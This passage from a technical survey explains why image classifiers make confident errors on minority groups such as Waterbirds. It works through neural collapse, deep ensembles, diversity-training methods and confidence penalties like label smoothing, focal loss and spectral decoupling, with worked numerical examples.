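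Collapse is also weak evidence of which features a network uses. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that collapse occurs even with random training labels. A network can therefore collapse a class using the core feature, the shortcut or memorized details.

### Minority collapse affects small classes

Despite its similar name, *minority collapse* is a different problem, which concerns small classes rather than small groups within a class. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted that when some classes have many more images than others, the last-layer weights of the small classes merge into a single vector once the imbalance passes a finite threshold. They then observed this in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with seven large classes and three small ones.

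Their prediction comes from a simplified model that keeps the last layer but replaces the rest of the network with features that can take any values, subject to a limit on their size. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold in a closely related model trained with cross-entropy. Minority collapse occurs when

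*λ*_Z > √*n*_B / *N*

where *n*_B is the number of images in each small class and *N* is the total number of training images. The strength of the penalties is *λ*_Z = √(*λ*_W *λ*_H), where *λ*_W penalizes large weights in the last layer and *λ*_H penalizes large features. If there are *k*_A large classes with *n*_A images each and *k*_B small ones, the same threshold in terms of the imbalance is

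*n*_A / *n*_B = (1/*k*_A) × [1/(*λ*_Z √*n*_B) − *k*_B]

With five large classes, five small classes of 100 images each and a *λ*_Z of 0.005, the small classes should merge when the large ones are three times their size. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with these settings, and the small classes merged at about 300 images per large class, as predicted. However, all ten classes merged at a smaller imbalance than predicted.

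Minority collapse can't explain confident errors on waterbirds in forests. The groups within a class share a label, so they share a weight vector from the start. The theorem also assumes at least two small classes, and Waterbirds has only one. Finally, minority collapse leaves a network unable to distinguish between the merged classes. If three small classes have the same weights and bias term, their logits are always equal, so none of them can have a probability above one third.

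Hong and Ling prove that the features within each class collapse in their model even when the classes differ in size. They found the same collapse in three real networks on two datasets, with the largest classes up to five times the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by only 3.3 to 1, so unequal class sizes alone probably wouldn't prevent collapse there.

### A shortcut can stop the collapse

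Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, tested what happens when the imbalance is within classes. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually appears with its own kind of image damage, such as blur, frost or noise. The damage is the shortcut, and it doesn't match the class in 5% of the training images. They trained one network on these images for 500 passes and another on ordinary CIFAR-10.

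On ordinary CIFAR-10, the features collapsed as expected. On the biased images, accuracy on the majority images rose and the measures of collapse fell quickly for about the first 60 passes, as the network organized its features by the type of damage. Then the measures stopped falling. The training loss still fell to zero, but accuracy on the minority images stayed low and their features remained poorly collapsed. Wang and colleagues saw similar behavior on colored digits and on photos of cats and dogs in which the animal's color was the shortcut.

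They attribute the stall to the order of learning. Each training image pulls its class's last-layer weights towards its own features, and images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly pull less. At first all images pull about equally, so the majority supplies about 95% of the total. By the time each minority image pulls harder than each majority image, the network has already arranged its features around the shortcut, and the minority images are too few to change them easily.

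Training loss can reach zero even if the groups have different features. In the earlier example of memorization, a majority and a minority training image both score +6, so the network can classify both confidently. If an image's features are its core, shortcut and memorized parts, the majority image has features (1, 5, 0) and the minority image has (1, −5, 10), which are 14.1 units apart.

Wang and colleagues also trained a network that didn't need to build the shortcut into its features. They attached a fixed vector to each training image to identify its type of damage, and replaced this vector with zeros at test time. With 5% minority images, accuracy on an unbiased test set rose from 39.5% to 65.3%, and the features came closer to full collapse. If collapse itself caused minority errors, we would expect the more collapsed network to do worse. But the method also changes what the network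 learns, so the comparison doesn't show that collapse is beneficial.

### Measurements on the standard benchmarks

Hill and colleagues measured collapse on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the images and a pretrained BERT on the text. The standard training length was 100 passes through the data for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA. NC1 fell during the first few passes and then stayed roughly level. They found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard length on any dataset, and NC1 still wasn't approaching zero after more than three times as many steps. A Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, gave similar results on both image datasets.

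On every dataset, NC1 on held-out images was also within a factor of ten of its value on the training images. If only the training images' features had collapsed, the gap should have been much larger.

The features that the last layer uses may have collapsed further than NC1 indicates, because Hill and colleagues apparently measured features from an earlier stage. Their ResNet-50 feature vectors contained 100,352 numbers, which is 2,048 features at each of 49 positions in the image, and the network averages over those positions before its last layer. Two photos with a bird in different places can have different features before the averaging but similar averages.

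Hill and colleagues also had to approximate NC1, using ten random vectors, because an exact calculation for the ResNet-50 would have needed 150 GiB of memory. They argue that the estimate becomes more precise as the number of features grows, but this assumes that the matrix in the calculation has many independent directions. With two classes it has only one, and their variance formula then gives a relative error of at least 45%. An error of about that size wouldn't hide a fall of several orders of magnitude, especially as they averaged three training runs.

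Hill and colleagues also trained their networks differently from Papyan and colleagues. They started from pretrained networks, used a learning rate of 0.00001 and randomly flipped and cropped the images, while Papyan and colleagues used higher learning rates and trained on the same unaltered images on every pass. Hill and colleagues' result therefore applies to the usual way of training on these benchmarks, and a network trained differently might still collapse on Waterbirds.

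A low NC1 would not have proved that the minority images had merged with the rest of their class, because NC1 averages over all images. Suppose 95% of each class sits at +1 or −1, and the other 5%, the minority images, sits on the wrong side of zero at two thirds of that distance. Every minority image is then misclassified, yet NC1 is only about 0.08.

Hill and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by retraining the last layer on held-out images, whose features haven't collapsed. If collapsed training features bias that layer, retraining it this way should improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are just as unbalanced as before. Without any rebalancing, though, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the original on all four datasets. It helped substantially when the held-out groups were better balanced than the training groups, so the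 researchers concluded that group balance, not the reversal of collapse, explains most of retraining's success.

### Do new images collapse too?

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish two ways collapse could extend to new images. In *strong test collapse*, the network maps each new image to the point for its correct class. They consider this impossible in practice because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to separate the classes as well as the best possible classifier.

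In *weak test collapse*, each new image lands on one of the class points, but not necessarily the right one. The last column of the earlier table assumes this happens. Hui and colleagues show that it is possible in principle, since extra layers could convert a network's decision into one fixed vector per class. They consider it unlikely in an ordinary network, which would have to map a continuous range of photos onto a few exact points.

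In their experiments, training images often collapsed but new images did not, in either sense, as with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Larger training sets brought new images closer to collapse but made the training images collapse less. A network can therefore reduce each training class to nearly a point and still classify new images with varying confidence.

The network can still be highly confident when collapse is incomplete. In the two-class example, it labels a new image at −0.8 "landbird" with 99.2% confidence, even though the image has not reached the landbird mean. Hui and colleagues measured whole test sets, not minority groups, so their results don't show whether new minority images gather loosely around the wrong class mean.

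### Differences that survive inside a collapsed class

Even when the features of training images collapse, the network may preserve very small differences between groups. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five combined labels until convergence. The features of each pair appeared to collapse, but the researchers recovered the original ten classes by grouping the features by similarity, without using labels.

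The two halves of each pair are like two groups within a class, because the training labels don't distinguish between them. But the halves are equally large, whereas a minority group in Waterbirds makes up only 5% of its class. A group that small might be harder to recover by clustering.

Such surviving differences would have little effect on confidence. If two training images in the same class differ by 0.01 along the line in the two-class example, their scores differ by 0.06, and both have a confidence of about 99.8%. A new last layer could respond much more strongly to the same difference, so core features can still be recoverable after an apparent collapse.

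Neural collapse is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of confident minority errors on the standard benchmarks. Hill and colleagues saw no collapse on Waterbirds or CelebA, even though they trained for more passes than Jones and colleagues on both, but the two studies used different settings. Shortcut reliance, together with growing scores, can produce confident errors without collapse. Collapse could matter more for networks trained from random weights for hundreds of passes, but only if new minority images also gather near the wrong class mean. Even then, it would mainly raise the confidence of errors close to the boundary.

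## Why do separately trained networks agree on the same errors?

The explanations so far concern single networks. Engineers who need trustworthy probabilities often use a *deep ensemble* instead: they train several networks separately and average their probabilities. The networks usually share the same architecture, settings and training images. They differ only in their random starting weights, the shuffled order of the images, and the random flips and crops of each image.

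Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks on face photos and chest X-rays. On every task, the ensemble's probabilities matched the observed frequencies better than a single network's did. But an ensemble can lower confidence in a minority-group error only if some of its members don't make that error.

### How averaging lowers confidence

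Suppose five networks each classify an image with 98.2% confidence, and three of them are right. The ensemble's probability for the true label is

(3 × 98.2% + 2 × 1.8%) / 5 = 59.6%

The ensemble is uncertain even though each network is confident. If only two of the five networks were right, the ensemble would choose the wrong label, again with 59.6% confidence. A hospital that accepts only predictions with at least 80% confidence would send the image to a doctor in either case.

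An ensemble averages its networks' probabilities, so if every network gives the wrong label a probability of at least 95%, the ensemble does too, however many networks it has.

### What a random start changes

In the three-part score, the core and shortcut parts come from patterns that run through the whole training set, and every member trains on the same set. The memorized part comes from details of single images, and chance can affect which details a network uses. Here are five networks that differ only in how those details happen to affect one new minority image:

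| Network | Core part | Shortcut part | Memorized part | Score | Confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −5 | +1 | −3 | 95.3% |
| 2 | +1 | −5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | 97.1% |
| 3 | +1 | −5 | 0 | −4 | 98.2% |
| 4 | +1 | −5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 98.9% |
| 5 | +1 | −5 | −1 | −5 | 99.3% |
| Ensemble | | | | | 97.8% |

The ensemble is less than half a percentage point less confident than the middle network. All five networks choose the same wrong label, and the standard deviation of their probabilities is only about 1.5 percentage points, so a user who looked for disagreement as a warning would find almost none. (Monte Carlo dropout has a similar weakness, because all of its runs come from one network with one shortcut.)

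Schweighofer and colleagues measure disagreement with a quantity called *predictive diversity*:

log(average probability of the true label) − average of log(probability of the true label)

Averaging lowers the cross-entropy loss by this amount. The reduction is 0.23 for the five networks in the table, whose average loss of 4.02 falls to 3.80, and 1.10 for the earlier image that three of five networks got right.

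The scores might vary more than in this example. In the linear task with 21 inputs per minority example, memorized details shifted the scores of new images with a standard deviation of 2.2. Even if those shifts were independent from one network to the next, a very large ensemble would give the wrong label a probability of about 92% on an image whose scores average −4.

Soudry and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained on separable data approaches the max-margin direction from any starting weights, so all members trained on the same data approach the same direction. Deep networks can fit the same images in many different ways, so chance can affect the result more.

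### Networks that share their errors

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on artificial data whose simplest feature, a linear one, was uninformative for half of the examples. A classifier that used only this feature could therefore reach about 75% accuracy. Each of the other features had seven slabs and was enough to classify every example correctly. Single networks scored about 75%, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks did no better. All the networks relied on the linear feature and misclassified the same examples.

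On a second dataset, every feature had five slabs, so all were equally simple. Networks with different random starts now relied on different features. Single networks again scored about 75%, this time because they overfitted the small training set, but ensembles of five and ten networks scored about 15 and 20 points higher. The random start can therefore determine which of several equally simple features a network uses, but in these experiments it didn't overcome simplicity bias.

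Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, found the same preference in many more networks. They made collages of four small pictures from different datasets, including a handwritten digit, and all four predicted the label. They trained 32 small networks at a time, repeated this five times, and tried several common methods for reducing overfitting. Every network relied on the digit alone. On test collages where only one of the other three pictures still matched the label, no network did better than guessing.

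These cases are extreme because the digit in the collages never points to the wrong label in training, and the linear feature in Shah and colleagues' first dataset does so only weakly, with values close to zero. In Waterbirds, the background clearly points to the wrong label in 240 training images, and using the bird can help each network fit them. Networks trained on photographs may therefore disagree more than those trained on collages.

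### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate networks will agree on most images even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called *error consistency*. If two networks have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong by chance is

expected overlap = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

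and error consistency is

*κ* = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

A *κ* of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means the networks are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

Suppose two networks each get 60 of 100 minority images right. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 16 images and both right on about 36, so the expected overlap would be 52%. If they instead share 35 errors, they are both right on 55 images, so the observed overlap is 90% and *κ* is 0.79.

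This is about as high as the highest value that Geirhos and colleagues found between ImageNet-trained networks, which was 0.793 for a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18 on 160 images that resemble line drawings. The two networks have different connections and very different depths. On the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, *κ* was 0.711 between a ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the brain's visual system. It averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and the ResNet-50.

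Geirhos and colleagues point out that such consistency may make ensembles of these networks less effective. Their comparison is only indirect evidence about deep ensembles, because the networks they compared have different architectures, while a deep ensemble trains one architecture from different random starts. Their measure also records only whether each answer is right. Two networks that are both wrong can therefore choose different labels among the 16 categories, and averaging their predictions would then lower the confidence. This can't happen with two classes, as in Waterbirds, because networks that are both wrong must choose the same label.

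### Ensembles that help disadvantaged groups

Other studies found that the groups a single network classifies least accurately gain the most from ensembles. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) compared single networks with ensembles of 20. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 78.2%. Accuracy on the single network's ten worst classes rose from 49.7% to 59.1%, while accuracy on its ten best classes rose by only about two points. Average accuracy stopped improving after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving with up to 50.

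Ko and colleagues explain this with *churn*, the share of images on which two networks predict different labels. Between networks with the same architecture and dataset, churn was 39.9% in the worst ten classes and 7.8% in the best ten. They conclude that the errors in the worst classes do not come from a systemic failure, so averaging can correct many of them. The order of the training images caused most of the variation between networks, and the random starting weights had little effect.

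Ko and colleagues also tested CelebA, where accuracy on blond men rose from 9.4% for a single ResNet-18 to 21.8% for the ensemble. The ensemble still mislabeled nearly four in five blond men. Ko and colleagues measured churn only on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so their conclusion about systemic failure may not apply to CelebA.

A majority vote can be right only on images that most of the ensemble's members get right, so its accuracy can be at most twice the members' average. If the members averaged 9.4% accuracy, like the single network, this limit would be 18.9%. Ko and colleagues' ensemble exceeded it, so either the single network was worse than a typical member, or averaging gave extra influence to members that were right with high confidence.

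In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025), Claucich, Hooker and colleagues also found that averaging narrows gaps between groups. On CelebA, an ensemble of 20 ResNet-50 networks improved accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women. On chest X-rays, women gained the most, and they overtook men with larger ensembles. For CelebA, however, the researchers had selected equal numbers of blond men, non-blond men, blond women and non-blond women to avoid the known shortcut. Their result shows that averaging helps when one group is harder to classify, but it is weak evidence about errors that classifiers make by using gender as a shortcut.

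Schweighofer and colleagues found that ensembles often benefit the group that already does better. When their networks classified the age of people in photos, averaging the networks' predictions raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap between men and women in the rate of correctly identified positive cases by 1.7 points. On other tasks the gap stayed the same or narrowed. Groups tended to benefit unequally when the networks' predictions varied more for one group than for another.

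A controlled experiment by Schweighofer and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained networks to distinguish T-shirts from shirts in pictures made of two halves. In one group of pictures, both halves showed the same photo. In the other, the halves showed different photos of the same kind of garment, so a network could rely on either half or combine them. Networks disagreed more on the second group, and only that group gained significantly from averaging the networks' predictions. When the researchers gradually replaced the second photo with random noise, both the disagreement and the difference in gains between the groups shrank.

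### Which errors can averaging remove?

The findings are compatible because minority images can have two kinds of error. Some images have a low average score across networks because of the shortcut. Others have an average score near zero, and accidental details decide whether a particular network gets them right. The next table shows what a very large ensemble would do if the memorized parts were independent between networks, which is the best case for averaging:

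| Average score | Standard deviation between networks | Networks that choose the wrong label | Ensemble's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.7 | nearly all | wrong, 98% confident |
| −4 | 2.2 | 97% | wrong, 92% confident |
| −1 | 3.0 | 63% | wrong, 61% confident |
| +0.9 | 3.0 | 38% | correct, 60% confident |

Averaging corrects the last image and makes the error on the third much less confident. It barely changes the first, where the networks agree because they share a shortcut. A group's accuracy can therefore rise substantially while its most confident errors remain. This fits the CelebA results, where averaging helped even without balanced groups but left most blond men mislabeled.

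The third row shows how an ensemble could also lower a group's accuracy. A single network classifies such an image correctly 37% of the time, but the ensemble always gets it wrong. Averaging makes the typical prediction more consistent, and for some minority images that prediction is based on the shortcut.

None of these studies reports the probabilities an ensemble gives its wrong answers on Waterbirds or CelebA. Schweighofer and colleagues come closest to measuring how ensembling affects confidence. In a representative task, they could set a single network's decision threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 with similar accuracy, which suggests that few predictions fell in that range. An ensemble's accuracy depended much more on the threshold, so averaging must have made some predictions less extreme. But these results cover whole datasets, and an ensemble can become better calibrated overall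 by correcting random errors while staying confident in errors caused by a shortcut.

Giving more weight to some members did not reliably help either. Schweighofer and colleagues tried choosing the weights on a validation set and weighting each network by its unfairness. On average, the results fell between those of single networks and those of the ordinary ensemble. Using a different decision threshold for each group worked better and kept the ensemble's accuracy, but it requires knowing which group each new image belongs to.

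### Training networks to use different features

If networks don't disagree by chance, training can penalize them for being too similar. Teney and colleagues do this by comparing *input gradients*, which show how a network's top score responds to small changes in each of its inputs. Two networks that rely on the same feature have gradients that point in similar directions. The objective for a collection of networks is

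sum of the networks' training losses + *λ* × sum over pairs of networks and training images of (gradient₁ · gradient₂)

where the dot is the inner product and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear version of the worked example, a network's gradient is its pair of weights on the bird and the background, say (1, 5). A second network with weights (5, 1) has an inner product of 10 with the first. One with weights (5, −1) has an inner product of zero, and it classifies minority images correctly because the bird dominates its score.

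The method trains on ordinary labeled images and needs no group labels at this stage. To save computation, the networks can share most of their layers and each have only a small classifier of their own. With the penalty, the networks could learn patterns in the collages that ordinary training ignores. Teney and colleagues also report record results at the time on two photo benchmarks, one for recognizing activities despite misleading visual cues and one for recognizing objects across different visual styles.

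The aim is to select one good network from the collection rather than average them all. This requires outside information, such as a small labeled set in which the shortcut no longer works, because networks that use the shortcut also do well on ordinary validation images. Teney and colleagues therefore report the accuracy of the best network in each collection, but a user without such information might not find that network.

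Averaging could still help if the networks differ enough. Suppose one network relies on the background and gives a minority-group image a score of −4, while another relies on the bird and gives it +4. Their average probability is 50%, so the image would go to the doctor. On a majority-group image, they might give scores of +6 and +4, and the ensemble would be right with 99% confidence. But if 31 networks relied on the background and only one relied on the bird, the ensemble would still be 95% confident in the wrong label for the minority-group image.

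### Disagreement on unlabeled images

Two other methods use unlabeled images to find where networks could disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which gives one network several output layers, called heads. All heads learn to classify the labeled training images. On the unlabeled images, the training objective penalizes the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions, which is how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Another term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels realistic, so a head can't reduce the penalty by always giving the same answer. A few additional labels then determine which head to use.

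D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) by Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, trains networks one after another. The second network learns the labeled images and also minimizes this loss on the unlabeled ones:

−log[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the first and second networks give to "waterbird". The expression in brackets is the chance that the two networks disagree if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. On a waterbird that the first network labels "landbird" with 98.2% confidence, the second network's loss is about 3.3 if it gives the same answer with the same confidence, but only 0.04 if it is equally confident in "waterbird".

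Both objectives depend heavily on which unlabeled images are available. Suppose the two classes are equally common, one classifier uses only the background and the other uses only the bird, and neither makes any other errors:

| Unlabeled images where the background conflicts with the bird | Mutual information, which DivDis minimizes | Share of images with disagreement, which D-BAT rewards |
|---|---|---|
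| 5% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 100% |

DivDis favors this pair most when half of the unlabeled images contain a conflict, because one classifier's answer then doesn't help predict the other's. D-BAT favors it most when all of the images contain a conflict. If the unlabeled images resemble the Waterbirds training set, where 5% contain a conflict, both methods penalize this pair, even though it is the one a user would want. D-BAT would push the second network to give wrong answers on the other 95%.

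Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2024) criticize both methods on these grounds in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They also found that success depends on the network's architecture and pretraining, and that the best choice of architecture and pretraining depends on the unlabeled images. A penalty on agreement doesn't specify what the second network should use instead of the background. It could use the bird, but also the lighting or the colors near the edge of the picture. Which of these it learns most easily depends on its architecture and the features it has before training starts.

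## Does training that penalizes confidence help?

The simplest way to make a classifier less confident is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit of a trained network by the same number, called the temperature. Engineers usually pick the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out images. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels or, in a two-class task, the ranking of images by confidence.

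In the worked example, majority images score +6 and minority images −4. The best temperature then depends on how many minority images the held-out set contains:

| Temperature | How it was chosen | Majority image, correct | Minority image, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No scaling | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| 1.76 | Best fit with 5% minority images | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| 4 | Example used earlier | 81.8% | 73.1% |
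| 12.8 | Best fit with 50% minority images | 61.5% | 57.7% |

A held-out set that resembles the training data produces a mild correction, and the wrong label keeps a probability of 90.7%. With a balanced set, the correction is so strong that the classifier has low confidence even on the majority images, all of which it classifies correctly.

Penalizing confidence during training can do more than temperature scaling, because it can change how much the network relies on the background and on the bird. But the penalty can also just shrink the scores, and then it has the same limits as temperature scaling.

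### What each penalty does to a large margin

The table compares ordinary cross-entropy with four alternatives for a two-class task. Here *p* is the probability of the true label, *m* is the margin and *H* is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The "push" is how strongly training raises an image's margin, and a negative push lowers it.

| Method | Loss on one image | Push at margin −4 | Push at margin +6 | Margin where the push stops |
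|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log *p* | 0.98 | 0.0025 | never |
| Label smoothing, *α* = 0.1 | −log *p* + *αm*/2 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 2.9 |
| Focal loss, *γ* = 1 | −(1 − *p*)^*γ* log *p* | 1.04 | 0.00001 | never |
| Entropy penalty, *β* = 0.3 | −log *p* − *βH* | 1.00 | −0.002 | 3.4 |
| Logit penalty, *λ* = 0.1 | −log *p* + *λm*²/2 | 1.38 | −0.60 | 1.6 |

*Label smoothing* takes a share *α* of the true label's 100% target and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes. With two classes and an *α* of 0.1, the targets are 95% and 5%, and the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.9.

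*Focal loss* gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well. Scores can still grow without limit, but they grow more slowly. A minority image with a score of −4 has about 400 times as much influence as a majority image with a score of +6 under cross-entropy, and about 85,000 times as much under this focal loss. The extra influence could help the network learn about birds, or it could make the network memorize the minority images sooner.

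An *entropy penalty* rewards predictions that spread their probability over the classes. The optimal margin under this penalty is finite, but the penalty only weakly reduces margins that are far above the optimum.

During training, *logit normalization* divides the logit vector by its length and by a constant *τ* before the softmax. With two classes, this keeps the margin between −√2/*τ* and +√2/*τ*, so a *τ* of 1 limits confidence to 80% for both right and wrong answers. If a network's two logits are always equal and opposite, every image gets the same confidence, and a threshold can't separate errors from correct predictions.

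At a margin of −4, label smoothing is the only method in the table with a weaker gradient than cross-entropy. Its extra term, *αm*/2, is negative when the margin is negative, so it slightly lowers the loss for a confident error.

### Label smoothing makes errors harder to detect

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested how label smoothing affects the ranking of predictions by confidence. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing between runs. Smoothing could slightly lower the error rate when the networks answered on every input. But as the confidence threshold for answering rose, the smoothed networks did worse than the ordinary ones, and more smoothing widened the gap. When at most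 1% errors were allowed on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could answer on almost none of the images.

In one street scene, an ordinary network and a smoothed one both mislabeled part of the sidewalk as road. The error was among the ordinary network's uncertain predictions, but the smoothed network was very confident in it.

Xia and colleagues then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photos with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. They kept the most confident 10% of each ResNet-50's predictions:

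| Smoothing *α* | Photos kept | Errors on photos | Sketches kept | Errors on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |

The damage was greatest on the images least like the training data. The same might happen with minority images, but the comparison is loose because a sketch lacks the usual color and texture, whereas a minority image contains a familiar cue that indicates the wrong label.

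The explanation comes from the slope of the loss. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds this much downward pressure on the largest logit:

*α*(1 − *P*_error) − *α*/*K*

where *P*_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. On ImageNet with an *α* of 0.1, the pressure is about 0.1 for a prediction that is certainly right and about zero for one that is certainly wrong. With two classes it is +0.05 and −0.05. Smoothing therefore holds down the confidence of correct predictions more than that of errors, so the errors move up in the ranking.

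Xia and colleagues largely repaired the ranking with a form of logit normalization applied after training. They divided each image's logits by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the confidence. Among predictions with the same softmax probability, the smoothed network's errors tended to have larger top logits than its correct answers, so the division moved those errors down the ranking. The normalization made little difference to networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

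This repair can't work in the same form on Waterbirds, which has only two classes. Xia and colleagues first subtract the average logit, which here leaves +*m*/2 and −*m*/2. Dividing these two values by their overall size then gives every image the same confidence.

### Focal loss on Waterbirds and CelebA

*Change is Hard* (2023) reports results for focal loss on minority groups. It compares many training methods on the same pretrained ResNet-50, with three runs each. One of them, Mixup, trains on blends of two images with their labels blended to match, so it softens the targets somewhat as label smoothing does.

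| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 84.1% | 12.9 |
| Waterbirds | Focal loss | 71.6% | 89.3% | 6.9 |
| Waterbirds | Mixup | 78.2% | 89.5% | 7.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 95.1% | 3.3 |
| CelebA | Focal loss | 59.1% | 94.9% | 3.2 |
| CelebA | Mixup | 57.8% | 95.4% | 2.5 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole test set, in percentage points. Focal loss raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by less than the standard deviation between ERM runs (4.7 points) and lowered it on CelebA. The benchmark selected models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so these figures are optimistic for every method.

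Focal loss gives a lower calibration error than ERM on Waterbirds, but most of the improvement probably comes from better accuracy rather than lower confidence. If the networks were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their calibration error. This sum is 97.0% for ERM and 96.2% for focal loss, so average confidence fell by less than one point while accuracy rose by five.

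On CelebA, calibration error barely reflects the errors on blond men, who make up 180 of the 19,962 test images. If ERM mislabeled 37% of them with complete confidence, those 67 errors would add about 0.3 points to the calibration error.

Choosing a network because it seems well calibrated can therefore lead to poor worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* compares 14 ways to select a model when nobody has labeled the groups. Picking the model with the lowest calibration error was the worst on average, with worst-group accuracy 11.0 points below the best available choice on Waterbirds and 20.5 points below it on CelebA. Picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class reduced those gaps to 0.8 and 5.0 points.

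### Spectral decoupling

The last row of the table of losses is *spectral decoupling*, which *Gradient Starvation* introduced to remedy the loss of training signal described earlier. It replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the square of each logit.

Penalizing the score instead of the weights matters when the shortcut feature has large values. Weight decay then favors the shortcut, because a large feature can produce a wide margin with small weights. A penalty on the score is the same whichever feature produces it, so the shortcut loses this advantage.

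Pezeshki and colleagues derive the method by rewriting training in terms of one number per image, *a*, which at the end of training equals the image's training weight, 1 − *p*. The image's margin is then log((1 − *a*)/*a*). With ordinary weight decay, the solution satisfies

log((1 − *a*_i)/*a*_i) = (1/*λ*) × sum over all images *j* of *K*_ij *a*_j

where *K*_ij measures how much the features of images *i* and *j* overlap. It is positive if the two images have the same label and negative if they have different labels. Thousands of landbirds in forests overlap with one another, so they raise one another's margins. Each of them also overlaps with a waterbird in a forest and lowers its margin.

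When the penalty applies to the logits, the overlaps cancel out of the equation, leaving

log((1 − *a*_i)/*a*_i) = *a*_i / *λ*

Each image's solution no longer depends on any other image. Its margin *m* satisfies 1/(1 + e^*m*) = *λm*, which is the same equation for every image, so all training images have the same margin. The earlier weight-decay calculation led to this equation too, but only because it assumed equal margins. With a *λ* of 0.1, each margin is 1.6 and each training image gets 84% confidence.

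The derivation assumes a linearized network, whose features stay fixed during training, with enough weights to give each training image any score. Such a network could also reach equal margins by memorizing. Suppose it keeps the worked example's proportions and shrinks every part:

| Image | Core part | Shortcut part | Memorized part | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, training | +0.27 | +1.36 | 0 | +1.63 | correct, 84% confident |
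| Minority, training | +0.27 | −1.36 | +2.72 | +1.63 | correct, 84% confident |
| Minority, new | +0.27 | −1.36 | 0 | −1.09 | wrong, 75% confident |

This network satisfies the equation exactly, but the penalty has only scaled down its logits, as a temperature of 3.7 would. So whether spectral decoupling helps with minority images depends on which of the many equal-margin solutions training reaches.

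A stronger penalty won't necessarily stop a classifier from relying on the shortcut. The penalty makes the scores smaller, and when they are very small, cross-entropy is nearly a parabola in the margin, so training becomes closer to training with squared loss. Lim and colleagues showed that squared loss can still favor the shortcut. In their experiment with four clusters of points, adding the penalty to squared loss did not move the boundary.

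### When do equal margins rule out the shortcut?

In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, equal margins are enough to prevent reliance on the shortcut if there are more training examples than input dimensions. Only a classifier that uses the core feature alone can then give every training example the same positive margin, *b*.

Two of the conditions show why. Ignoring noise, a majority example requires

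core weight + *B* × shortcut weight = *b*

and a minority example requires

core weight − *B* × shortcut weight = *b*

Subtracting one from the other gives a shortcut weight of zero. Noise could allow a nonzero shortcut weight by adding a suitable correction to each example, but in the simulation the classifier would have to satisfy 1,000 equations with only 300 weights. The max-margin classifier is less constrained because its margins don't have to be equal.

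When a model has more weights than training examples, many classifiers have equal margins, including some that rely on the shortcut, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, and only experiments support using the method there.

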